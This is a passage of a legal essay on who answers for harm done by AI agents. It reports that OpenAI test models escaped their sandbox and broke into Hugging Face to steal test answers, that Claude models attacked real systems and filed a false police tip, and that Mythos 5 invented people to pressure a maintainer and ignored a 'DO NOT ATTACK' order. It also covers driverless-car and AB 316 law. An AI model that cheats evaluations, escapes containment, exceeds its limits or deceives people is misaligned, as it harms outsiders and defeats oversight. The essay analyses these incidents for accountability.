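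Knowledge was also divided among four companies. Railway knew how its deletions and backups worked, PocketOS was best placed to know what the agent was working on, and the makers of the agent and its model knew the most about how it tended to behave. Nobody knew that these facts would combine that afternoon. *Bockhorst* doesn't help, because it combined what only one company, State Farm, knew and did.

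Crane also had a "written confession" from the agent. According to the copy of *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on a FreeBSD forum, the agent produced it when someone asked it to explain itself, and listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession may help to show which rules the agent had received, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent broke them, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterwards.

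### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests prompt models to attempt advanced attacks, and it had switched off the filters that normally block such attempts so that it could see the most the models could do. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access.

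The models found a way out through a previously unreported software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from its live database. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) says they did all this to cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The models also got into four accounts on four other services and used two of them to relay or store data.

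Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it, then had to work out what had happened. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It deactivated the prototype and tightened controls on its infrastructure, although this hindered its research. It also brought in outside reviewers and began notifying the owners of the other accounts. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

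Attribution is easier here than in the other two incidents. OpenAI built the models, set the task, ran the test and owned the environment where the intrusion began, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. If a person triggered the intrusion, that person was an OpenAI employee. OpenAI also can't rely on the route of the messages, as Perplexity successfully did in the Amazon case, because no customer's computer stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

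OpenAI's models partly meet the purpose-built test. OpenAI had set them up to break into computers, but they broke into Hugging Face's, which were not an intended target. In *MP3tunes*, by contrast, the software acted in the way its designers wanted, on the works they expected.

The programmer's-knowledge test favors OpenAI the most. The models themselves connected the evaluation to Hugging Face, and nothing published suggests that any employee had thought of it. A court that requires a person who intended to enter Hugging Face's systems will probably not find one.

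### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

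The three models behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned that it was in a simulation again. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

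Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of a much larger collection, about 481 million transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the July review had missed. In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or a token, and had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and briefed the White House.

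One of these cases began when Anthropic told a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing and filled in the form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description. The notification went to a spam folder. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay.

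The tip is a clearer example than the attack on Shambaugh of an agent starting something unasked, because choosing the task was the model's job. No person selected the page, so the button test identifies only the employee who launched the whole exercise. Anthropic fares worse under the purpose-built test, because it had designed a system to act on strangers' websites without asking the owners.

Anthropic's written instructions also show what its staff had anticipated. They barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. This omission may be careless, but the crime of making a false report normally requires a person who knows that the report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew that in July.

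### Replaying the British test

Anthropic explains its July incidents by what the models believed, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, has tested a similar explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

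AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately left internet access open, had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had set up no monitoring to watch the exercise live. Some of its prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this belief mattered by replaying the incident. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet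 was live. In some replays, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses, so that nothing reached the outside world. In others, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Of the six other models in the comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked when, if asked, they said that an attack would hurt real people.

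The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was himself an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all those the models used favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the replays with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

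A larger experiment tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four did so in 1 per cent or less. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, rather than the harm it might do.

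All the scenarios were hacking exercises, and the researchers had switched off the safety filters, so these figures do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its attacks may be weak evidence of how it treats real people. Newer Claude models behaved better but also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, which could explain the improvement. The finding about explicit warnings is harder to dismiss, because even a model that thought the situation was fictional had received a clear order within it.

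### Following orders, or going beyond them

Anthropic wrote in July that its models "did what their evaluation asked". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that both companies' incidents suggest the models were focused on their assigned tests and had no goals of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says of Anthropic's four incidents that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out". This view has considerable merit, because a capture-the-flag exercise is an instruction to break into something, and Anthropic had given the models false information about where they were.

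The description fits the other incidents less well. OpenAI's models had to escape their environment to reach Hugging Face, and they defeated the purpose of the test by stealing the answers. UK AISI stresses that its agent "was never instructed to deceive". Mythos 5 was not being obedient in the replays where it attacked despite an explicit prohibition.

Separating the goal from the means resolves much of the disagreement. People at OpenAI chose the goal, but nobody chose to pursue it through Hugging Face. Employment law has long dealt with workers who pursue an assigned goal by means their employer didn't choose. If a delivery driver speeds to finish his round and hits a cyclist, his employer usually has to pay, even if it had forbidden speeding, because the driver was doing its work. The employer may not have to pay if he had left his round for purposes of his own.

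By that comparison, OpenAI is responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face, since the models were working on its test. The attack on Shambaugh looks more like a frolic, because it did nothing to improve matplotlib. But the operator could not use that defence if DeMott is right that software cannot go on a frolic. The comparison also does not show that OpenAI committed a crime, since an employer who pays for the cyclist's injuries has not itself committed the crime of speeding.

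Anthropic's account suggests that the models were not pursuing aims of their own, which is reassuring about the technology but makes the attacks look more like Anthropic's acts. Emphasising that nobody had chosen the attacks would help the company answer any accusation that requires intent, but would make it harder to explain why it had so little control. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A court would not necessarily read this commitment about engineering as an admission of fault.

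### Negligence

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. It would not need to show that anyone intended the intrusion.

A defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. The epileptic driver in *Decina*, for example, could not have said where his car would leave the road. OpenAI had asked powerful models to look for ways into computers and had removed their filters, so the danger that they would try to get out of the test environment was fairly obvious. This weakens OpenAI's best argument on care, which is that the models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about.

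OpenAI also had warnings. Its technical report on the incident says that in May its agents used a piece of shared software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised the same software and caused an outage, and within days the models escaped through another flaw in it. A judge would want to know what OpenAI did after the outage, and whether anybody was watching the test between 9 and 13 July.

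OpenAI could reply that developers routinely test models with their filters off. AISI similarly calls its own arrangements common practice. American courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned their crews about. The court held the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radio sets. Few tug owners supplied them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

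The precautions here seem fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a defendant's later improvements to prove negligence, but can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Another company's improvements are easier to use as evidence, though they do not prove what was reasonable before the accident.

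AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July and Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. AISI has conceded that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anyone who repeats such a test now could hardly call the result a surprise, and after the replays, nobody can safely rely on a written prohibition alone.

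Causation should not be a serious obstacle. As in copyright, a model is not a third person, so OpenAI could not rely on the models' choice of target as an intervening cause. California's AB 316 also bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Loss is the weakest part of the claim. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial harm, such as the cost of staff time, unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage, or had a special relationship with the defendant. Hugging Face's main known harm was having to contain and investigate the intrusion. It could argue that the models damaged its property by interfering with its servers, but the result would depend on the state and the facts. PocketOS would face the same problem if it sued Railway or Cursor in negligence, and its contracts with them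 would probably matter more. A defendant could also argue that PocketOS was careless because the access token was so broad, and ask the court to reduce any damages.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove negligence. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, such an activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

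A test that invites unreleased models to break into computers has some of these features. Only a few organisations run such tests, and OpenAI's models escaped from an environment it regarded as highly isolated. But the harm to Hugging Face was not physical in the usual sense, and a judge would be making new law by extending the rule to stolen data. OpenAI could also argue that the danger came from poor containment, which reasonable care might have prevented. That argument would help it avoid strict liability but would strengthen the negligence claim against it.

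Product liability would also be hard to establish. It applies mainly to companies that sell or distribute defective products, and OpenAI had not sold the research prototype to anyone. PocketOS did use a commercial product, but courts disagree about whether software counts as a product, and they generally limit a business that has lost only money to claims under its contract.

The case for strict liability is therefore mostly about policy. The organisation that runs a test benefits from it and decides how to contain it, while an outsider like Hugging Face has no say. If careful testers never had to pay for escapes, the victims would bear part of the cost of safety research. But heavy liability could discourage testing, or discourage companies from searching their records as Anthropic did. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

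### Criminal intent

A prosecutor would have the hardest task, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access without authorisation, and a company normally commits such a crime only through a person who acts for it. OpenAI's staff intended their models to attack a test system that OpenAI was entitled to attack. Entering Hugging Face was not their purpose and, on the published facts, they were not practically certain that it would happen.

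If someone tries to shoot one man and kills another, criminal law can transfer his intention to the actual victim, so he is still a murderer. That doctrine would not apply here because it requires a guilty intention. The OpenAI employees had none, and were more like people at a licensed shooting range whose bullet goes through the wall.

Recklessness is a more realistic accusation. It would require proof that somebody at OpenAI saw the danger and went ahead anyway, perhaps after the outage in early July. The hacking statute would still require intentional access, though one of its offences covers reckless damage that follows. A prosecutor couldn't get around this by adding together what different employees knew, as the judges did with State Farm, because their combined knowledge may amount to a warning but not to an intention that none of them had.

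The models' behaviour looks much more purposeful than anything their makers did. The models tried thousands of actions, abandoned the ones that failed and kept going until they had the answers. If a human intruder had left the same record, a jury could easily infer that he meant to get in. There is an accountability gap for this offence, but it is narrower than it first appears because the same facts support a plausible claim that OpenAI was careless.

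### The European Commission's inquiries

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

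Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts internal tests outside the Commission's authority. This argument seems more persuasive for OpenAI's unreleased prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same intrusion. One advantage of an inquiry into containment over a hacking prosecution is that the Commission can examine the companies' precautions without first finding a person who meant to break into Hugging Face.

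## Driverless cars, AB 316 and statutes that settle responsibility in advance

Legislators can name in advance the person who must answer for what a machine does, which avoids much of the argument about whether the machine, its maker or its user acted. Australia's Parliament did this when it attributed the disability agency's automated decisions to the agency's chief executive. Some of the most developed rules of this kind cover driverless cars.

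### A driver without hands or feet

American safety standards define a car's driver as the occupant immediately behind the steering control. In November 2015 Google asked the regulator how the standards applied to a car it was developing without a steering wheel or pedals. Google suggested that the regulator could ignore the references to a driver, treat the car's computer system as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position even if the person in it couldn't drive.

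The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) identified the computer as the driver. NHTSA (2016) reasoned that since no occupant could drive the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Judge Smith relied on the word "whoever" to exclude the AI agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, but he was interpreting a statute that punishes people, whereas NHTSA was interpreting technical standards for equipment.

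The letter was of limited help to Google. NHTSA agreed that the computer was the driver, but the car still failed a standard that required a foot control for the brakes, because the computer had no feet and the car had no pedal. Another standard required warning lights that the driver could see. NHTSA was willing to accept that the lights might be "visible" to a computer, but it had no way to test this and so couldn't conclude that the car complied. It wrote that calling the system the driver "does not end the inquiry", and it confined its answer to Google's design.

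The letter also did not move any responsibility from Google to the computer. Under federal law, manufacturers certify their own cars and are responsible for safety defects. The transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, called the interpretation significant but said the burden of proving safety remained on the manufacturers, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). NHTSA risked little by calling a computer a driver because it already knew which company to hold responsible.

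### Whom the police can cite

The states write most traffic law, so they have had to decide who gets the ticket when a driverless car breaks it. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, an automated driving system that is switched on "is considered the driver or operator" when officials assess whether the car obeyed traffic law. The system can't pay a fine, so before a car may drive with no human driver, a person has to give the state a written statement that the car can follow the traffic laws and acknowledge that he may receive the citation if it doesn't. If the car runs a red light, the police can treat the system as the driver to establish the violation and then look up who signed the statement, without having to decide whether the company "ran" the light.

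An older version of Texas law, in FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code*, treated the owner of the driving system as the car's operator, even if the owner wasn't present, but solely for the purposes of traffic law. Under the current text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 545.454 — Vehicle Operators* (2026), the system itself "is the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of" traffic law. The change from "solely" to "including" broadens the rule. After a crash, a company might use the current text, read alone, to argue that the software was operating the car instead of the company.

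But the legislature also required companies to get state permission before running driverless cars commercially. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the department can restrict or revoke that permission, so it can act against a company whatever the statute calls the software.

Legislators can make one party liable for a crash and another responsible for traffic tickets. *Texas House Bill HB5117* (2025), as introduced, would have made the manufacturer of the driving system the operator solely for deciding liability after a collision. That would have helped an injured pedestrian much more than a rule about who gets the ticket for running a red light, though it would have left open whether she still had to prove that the "operator" drove carelessly.

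In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found nobody inside to ticket. The state closed this gap in its traffic rules in July 2026, and an officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict the company's cars or suspend its permit. Although the notice is not a fine, those sanctions are a far bigger threat than a traffic fine to a company with hundreds of taxis.

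### Britain's authorised company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles responsibility more fully. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The government specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. A regulator can fine that company or order it to put things right, and managers can be prosecuted if the company hides safety information.

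The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she is not guilty of any offence for how it drives, such as speeding. She remains responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. The car can also signal her to take over, and once she has had enough time to do so, she has a driver's duties again.

An earlier statute, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This leaves any dispute about the software to companies that can afford experts, after the victim has been paid.

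The British government plans to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have had no chance to test the immunity. The hard cases will probably concern the handover. A judge may have to decide whether someone who was reading a book had enough time to understand a warning and take the wheel.

### Two crashes with someone at the wheel

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was there to take over if it made a mistake. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone. They also found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that it had not been designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They criticised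 Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of safety drivers.

A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was much easier to prosecute than Uber. Her job was to watch the road, and criminal law can punish a failure to act. Uber contributed through design and staffing decisions made by many people, none of whom was in the car. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled. The British immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because it applies only to cars that don't need anyone to watch the road.

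Civil juries can divide responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee had caused the crash and had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

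In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jurors asked what each side had done wrong and how much it mattered, and did not have to decide whether McGee or Autopilot was "the driver". This approach suits shared control much better than looking for a single actor. But it took more than six years to get an answer, and a different jury could easily have chosen other percentages.

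### The defence that AB 316 bars

Unlike the rules for driverless cars, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to every kind of AI, but it only rules out one defence. Under its text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

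Legislators were mostly acting in advance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used the argument successfully, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's failed claim about its chatbot. The bill's sponsors did not want to wait for the courts, pointing out that it had taken 25 years to establish that Amazon's marketplace was subject to ordinary product liability law.

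The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives an example of how the law should work. A company sells navigation software for autonomous cars. To save money, it skips some recommended tests, including those around construction zones. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove negligence in the usual way. The company can argue that the carmaker shares the blame for not fitting a manual override, but it can't argue that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause that breaks the link between the skipped tests and the pedestrian's injuries.

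Now suppose the company had tested the software thoroughly, and the car accelerated for a reason no careful tester would have found. AB 316 still stops the company from blaming the software's autonomy, but the company doesn't need a defence to the negligence claim, which fails because the pedestrian can't prove carelessness. She might have a product liability claim, but she would have to show that the software was defective.

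TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, complained that the bill risked making companies strictly liable for any harm involving AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability, let alone impose strict liability". TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also worried that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The last-minute amendments of September 2025 largely address that concern by listing the defences that remain available.

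They also make the law harder to apply to agents. The legislature's analysis describes the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably as one the bill "seeks to foreclose", yet the final text lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. These can be reconciled if a company can't argue that the agent's choice was an independent cause but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm. Its lawyers will use the same evidence for both arguments, a log in which the agent comes up with a plan nobody expected. A judge may have to tell the jury to consider the log for one purpose and ignore it for the other.

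The Assembly committee raised two further questions that AB 316 doesn't fully answer. The first was whether the owners of a "rogue AI" will claim that it acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers do when a worker goes off on personal business. A court would probably treat that as the barred defence in different words. The second was what happens to claims that require intent, such as fraud. AB 316 doesn't help the victim prove intent. If a company's AI purchasing agent falsely claims charity status, the company can't blame the agent, but a seller suing for deceit must still prove the company's own state of mind.

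AB 316 has two other limits in the disputes over copying and hacking. As a state law, it can't change the requirements of a federal claim, such as the volition rule in copyright or the intent requirement in the hacking statute. And even in a state-law claim, a defendant could still blame its users rather than the AI, as Perplexity does in its main argument that its users make the copies.

### Europe's product rules

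The European Union has gone further by creating liability directly. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every care, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A court judging whether a product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

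A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect was likely. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

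These rules would have done little for the victims of the agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026. Only human beings can claim, so companies such as Hugging Face and PocketOS could not. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used solely for work, but not harm to reputation, which was Scott Shambaugh's complaint. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people sue over careless uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

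### "What do we do about the tool?"

In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the main American consumer protection agency), rejected the idea of the independent AI agent. At a Reuters event in Austin, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thought existing law was enough for now.

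Ferguson also claimed, too sweepingly, that whenever companies had said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. PocketOS's coding agent broke its written safety rules, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit prohibition in the British replays. Brinsa makes the point better by saying that PocketOS's agent never went beyond the access people had given it. A company can be responsible for giving an agent a powerful password even if it never told the agent to misuse it.

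His position is not law, and his own record suggests limits. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable merely because customers might misuse a product that also has lawful uses. The agency dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. The two positions are consistent if liability depends on who told the AI what to do. Rytr's customers would have chosen to deceive people, but OpenAI had no customer to blame for the intrusion into Hugging Face because it was running its own test.

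The agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the investigation covers safety controls, the handling of consumers' data and cases in which agents left their test environments. He expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Consumer protection law suits such an inquiry because the agency doesn't generally have to prove that a company intended to mislead or harm anyone. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with the hacking statute, which requires intentional access. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that this requirement makes the statute poorly suited to agents.

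### Agents with no fixed domain

The rules for driverless cars depend on a car having only one task. Arizona's statute refers to the system's "operational design domain", meaning the conditions it was built for, such as certain roads and weather. If the system fails and can no longer drive in those conditions, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. Regulators can test both, and they can compare the system with an ordinary driver.

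A general-purpose agent with a payment card and internet access has no such domain. The manager who told her purchasing agent to keep the office stocked did not list the websites it might visit or the contracts it might sign. Stopping isn't always safe either. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave them unusable, though stopping would have been the right choice at PocketOS. There is also no single human job to compare it with. A court could ask what a careful purchasing clerk would have done about the chairs, but it would need a different comparison for the agent's next task.

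A deployer can itself narrow an agent's domain. If the manager restricts the agent to five approved suppliers, caps its total monthly spending and blocks it from opening accounts, the agent becomes much more like a driverless taxi that operates only in central Phoenix. Legislators could then sensibly require a named company to vouch for it. Australia's disability agency must similarly limit its programs to deciding cases that fit written categories.

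Many agents today also resemble Tesla's Autopilot more than a driverless taxi, because a person is supposed to supervise them. If the law treats the office manager as her agent's supervisor, she could, like Vasquez, have to answer for a mistake she was supposed to catch, in her case the split chair order. The British approach would protect her while the agent works alone and make a named company responsible. But it would require somebody to certify that the agent is safe without supervision, and few developers could honestly do that for an agent with unlimited tasks.

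Choosing which company to hold responsible is also harder with AI agents. A British self-driving car has one authorised entity, whereas the deletion at PocketOS involved four companies. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects chains of agents from different vendors to be the next difficult area. Contracts between the companies can divide the cost among them, but they don't bind a consumer who wasn't a party to them.

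The British compensation rule may be the easiest part to copy. Legislators could require the business that deploys an agent to carry insurance, have the insurer pay outsiders first, and let the insurer recover the money from the developer or supplier afterwards. An outsider would not need to know which company's software had made the mistake. Setting the price and limits of cover would be difficult. Car insurers have decades of data on collisions, whereas an agent might cause losses as different as a deleted database and a defamed volunteer. Legislators would also have to decide which losses count, because with a duty to compensate every purely financial loss, the losses from a single incident could be too large to insure.

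## Proposals to infer intention from an AI system's behaviour

A legislature can decide which company must pay for a crash, but that doesn't help a court with wrongs that require intention, such as deceit or hacking. AI agents now do things that look deliberate even though no person intended the result. Some scholars would let courts infer a "functional intention" from how the agent behaved. Others would stop asking about intention, or would make the agent a legal person.

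### Intention as a legal tool

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, is the most developed proposal. Gervais and Nay start from the fact that courts have never been able to look inside anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Juries infer a defendant's purpose from what he did, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that intention is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular legal rule.

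The precedents show that courts can infer intention from indirect evidence or attribute a person's intention to a company, but not that they can find intention where no person had it. *Lucy* was about contract law, where a party's hidden intentions rarely matter. A jury infers purpose from conduct because it assumes that whoever acted has a mind. A corporation usually commits a crime through an employee who had the necessary intention.

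Gervais and Nay separate three matters that they think people confuse. Status is whether an AI system is a legal person with rights. Attribution is how the law assigns intention and responsibility for what the system does. Governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. They argue that a court can settle attribution without addressing status.

They anticipate the objection that giving legal effect to a system's intentions amounts to making it a legal person. They reply that attribution applies to one rule at a time, so a finding that counts in tort need not count in criminal law, whereas personhood would have consequences in every field. The system also gains no right to sue or own property. Most importantly, a human being or a company remains responsible: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Their example is *Anderson v. TikTok*, in which a federal appeals court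 treated an algorithm's recommendation of "Blackout Challenge" videos to a user as TikTok's own expressive conduct, not the algorithm's.

### Five factors and two experiments

Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five factors:

- **Autonomy and initiative:** how far the system's conduct went beyond what a person had told it to do.
- **Goal persistence:** whether it adapted to obstacles and kept pursuing the same objective.
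- **Inducement of reliance:** whether its designers meant it to win trust, for instance by simulating empathy or authority.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone, including the designers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- **Deployment context:** whether it worked in a risky field such as finance or healthcare, or with vulnerable people such as children.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026) that these factors are not yet elements of a recognised legal test. Gervais and Nay also don't say how many factors a court must find or how to weigh them.

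They ran two experiments to show that current agents display persistence and initiative. In one, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the researchers' software put obstacles in its way, such as missing components, file permission errors and a settings file that was corrupted halfway through. Over fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. When a command failed, it hardly ever just repeated it but tried another approach, and in some trials it started again in a different programming language. It succeeded more often against all four kinds of obstacle at once than against mild obstacles, apparently because small repairs were useless and it had to rethink the whole design.

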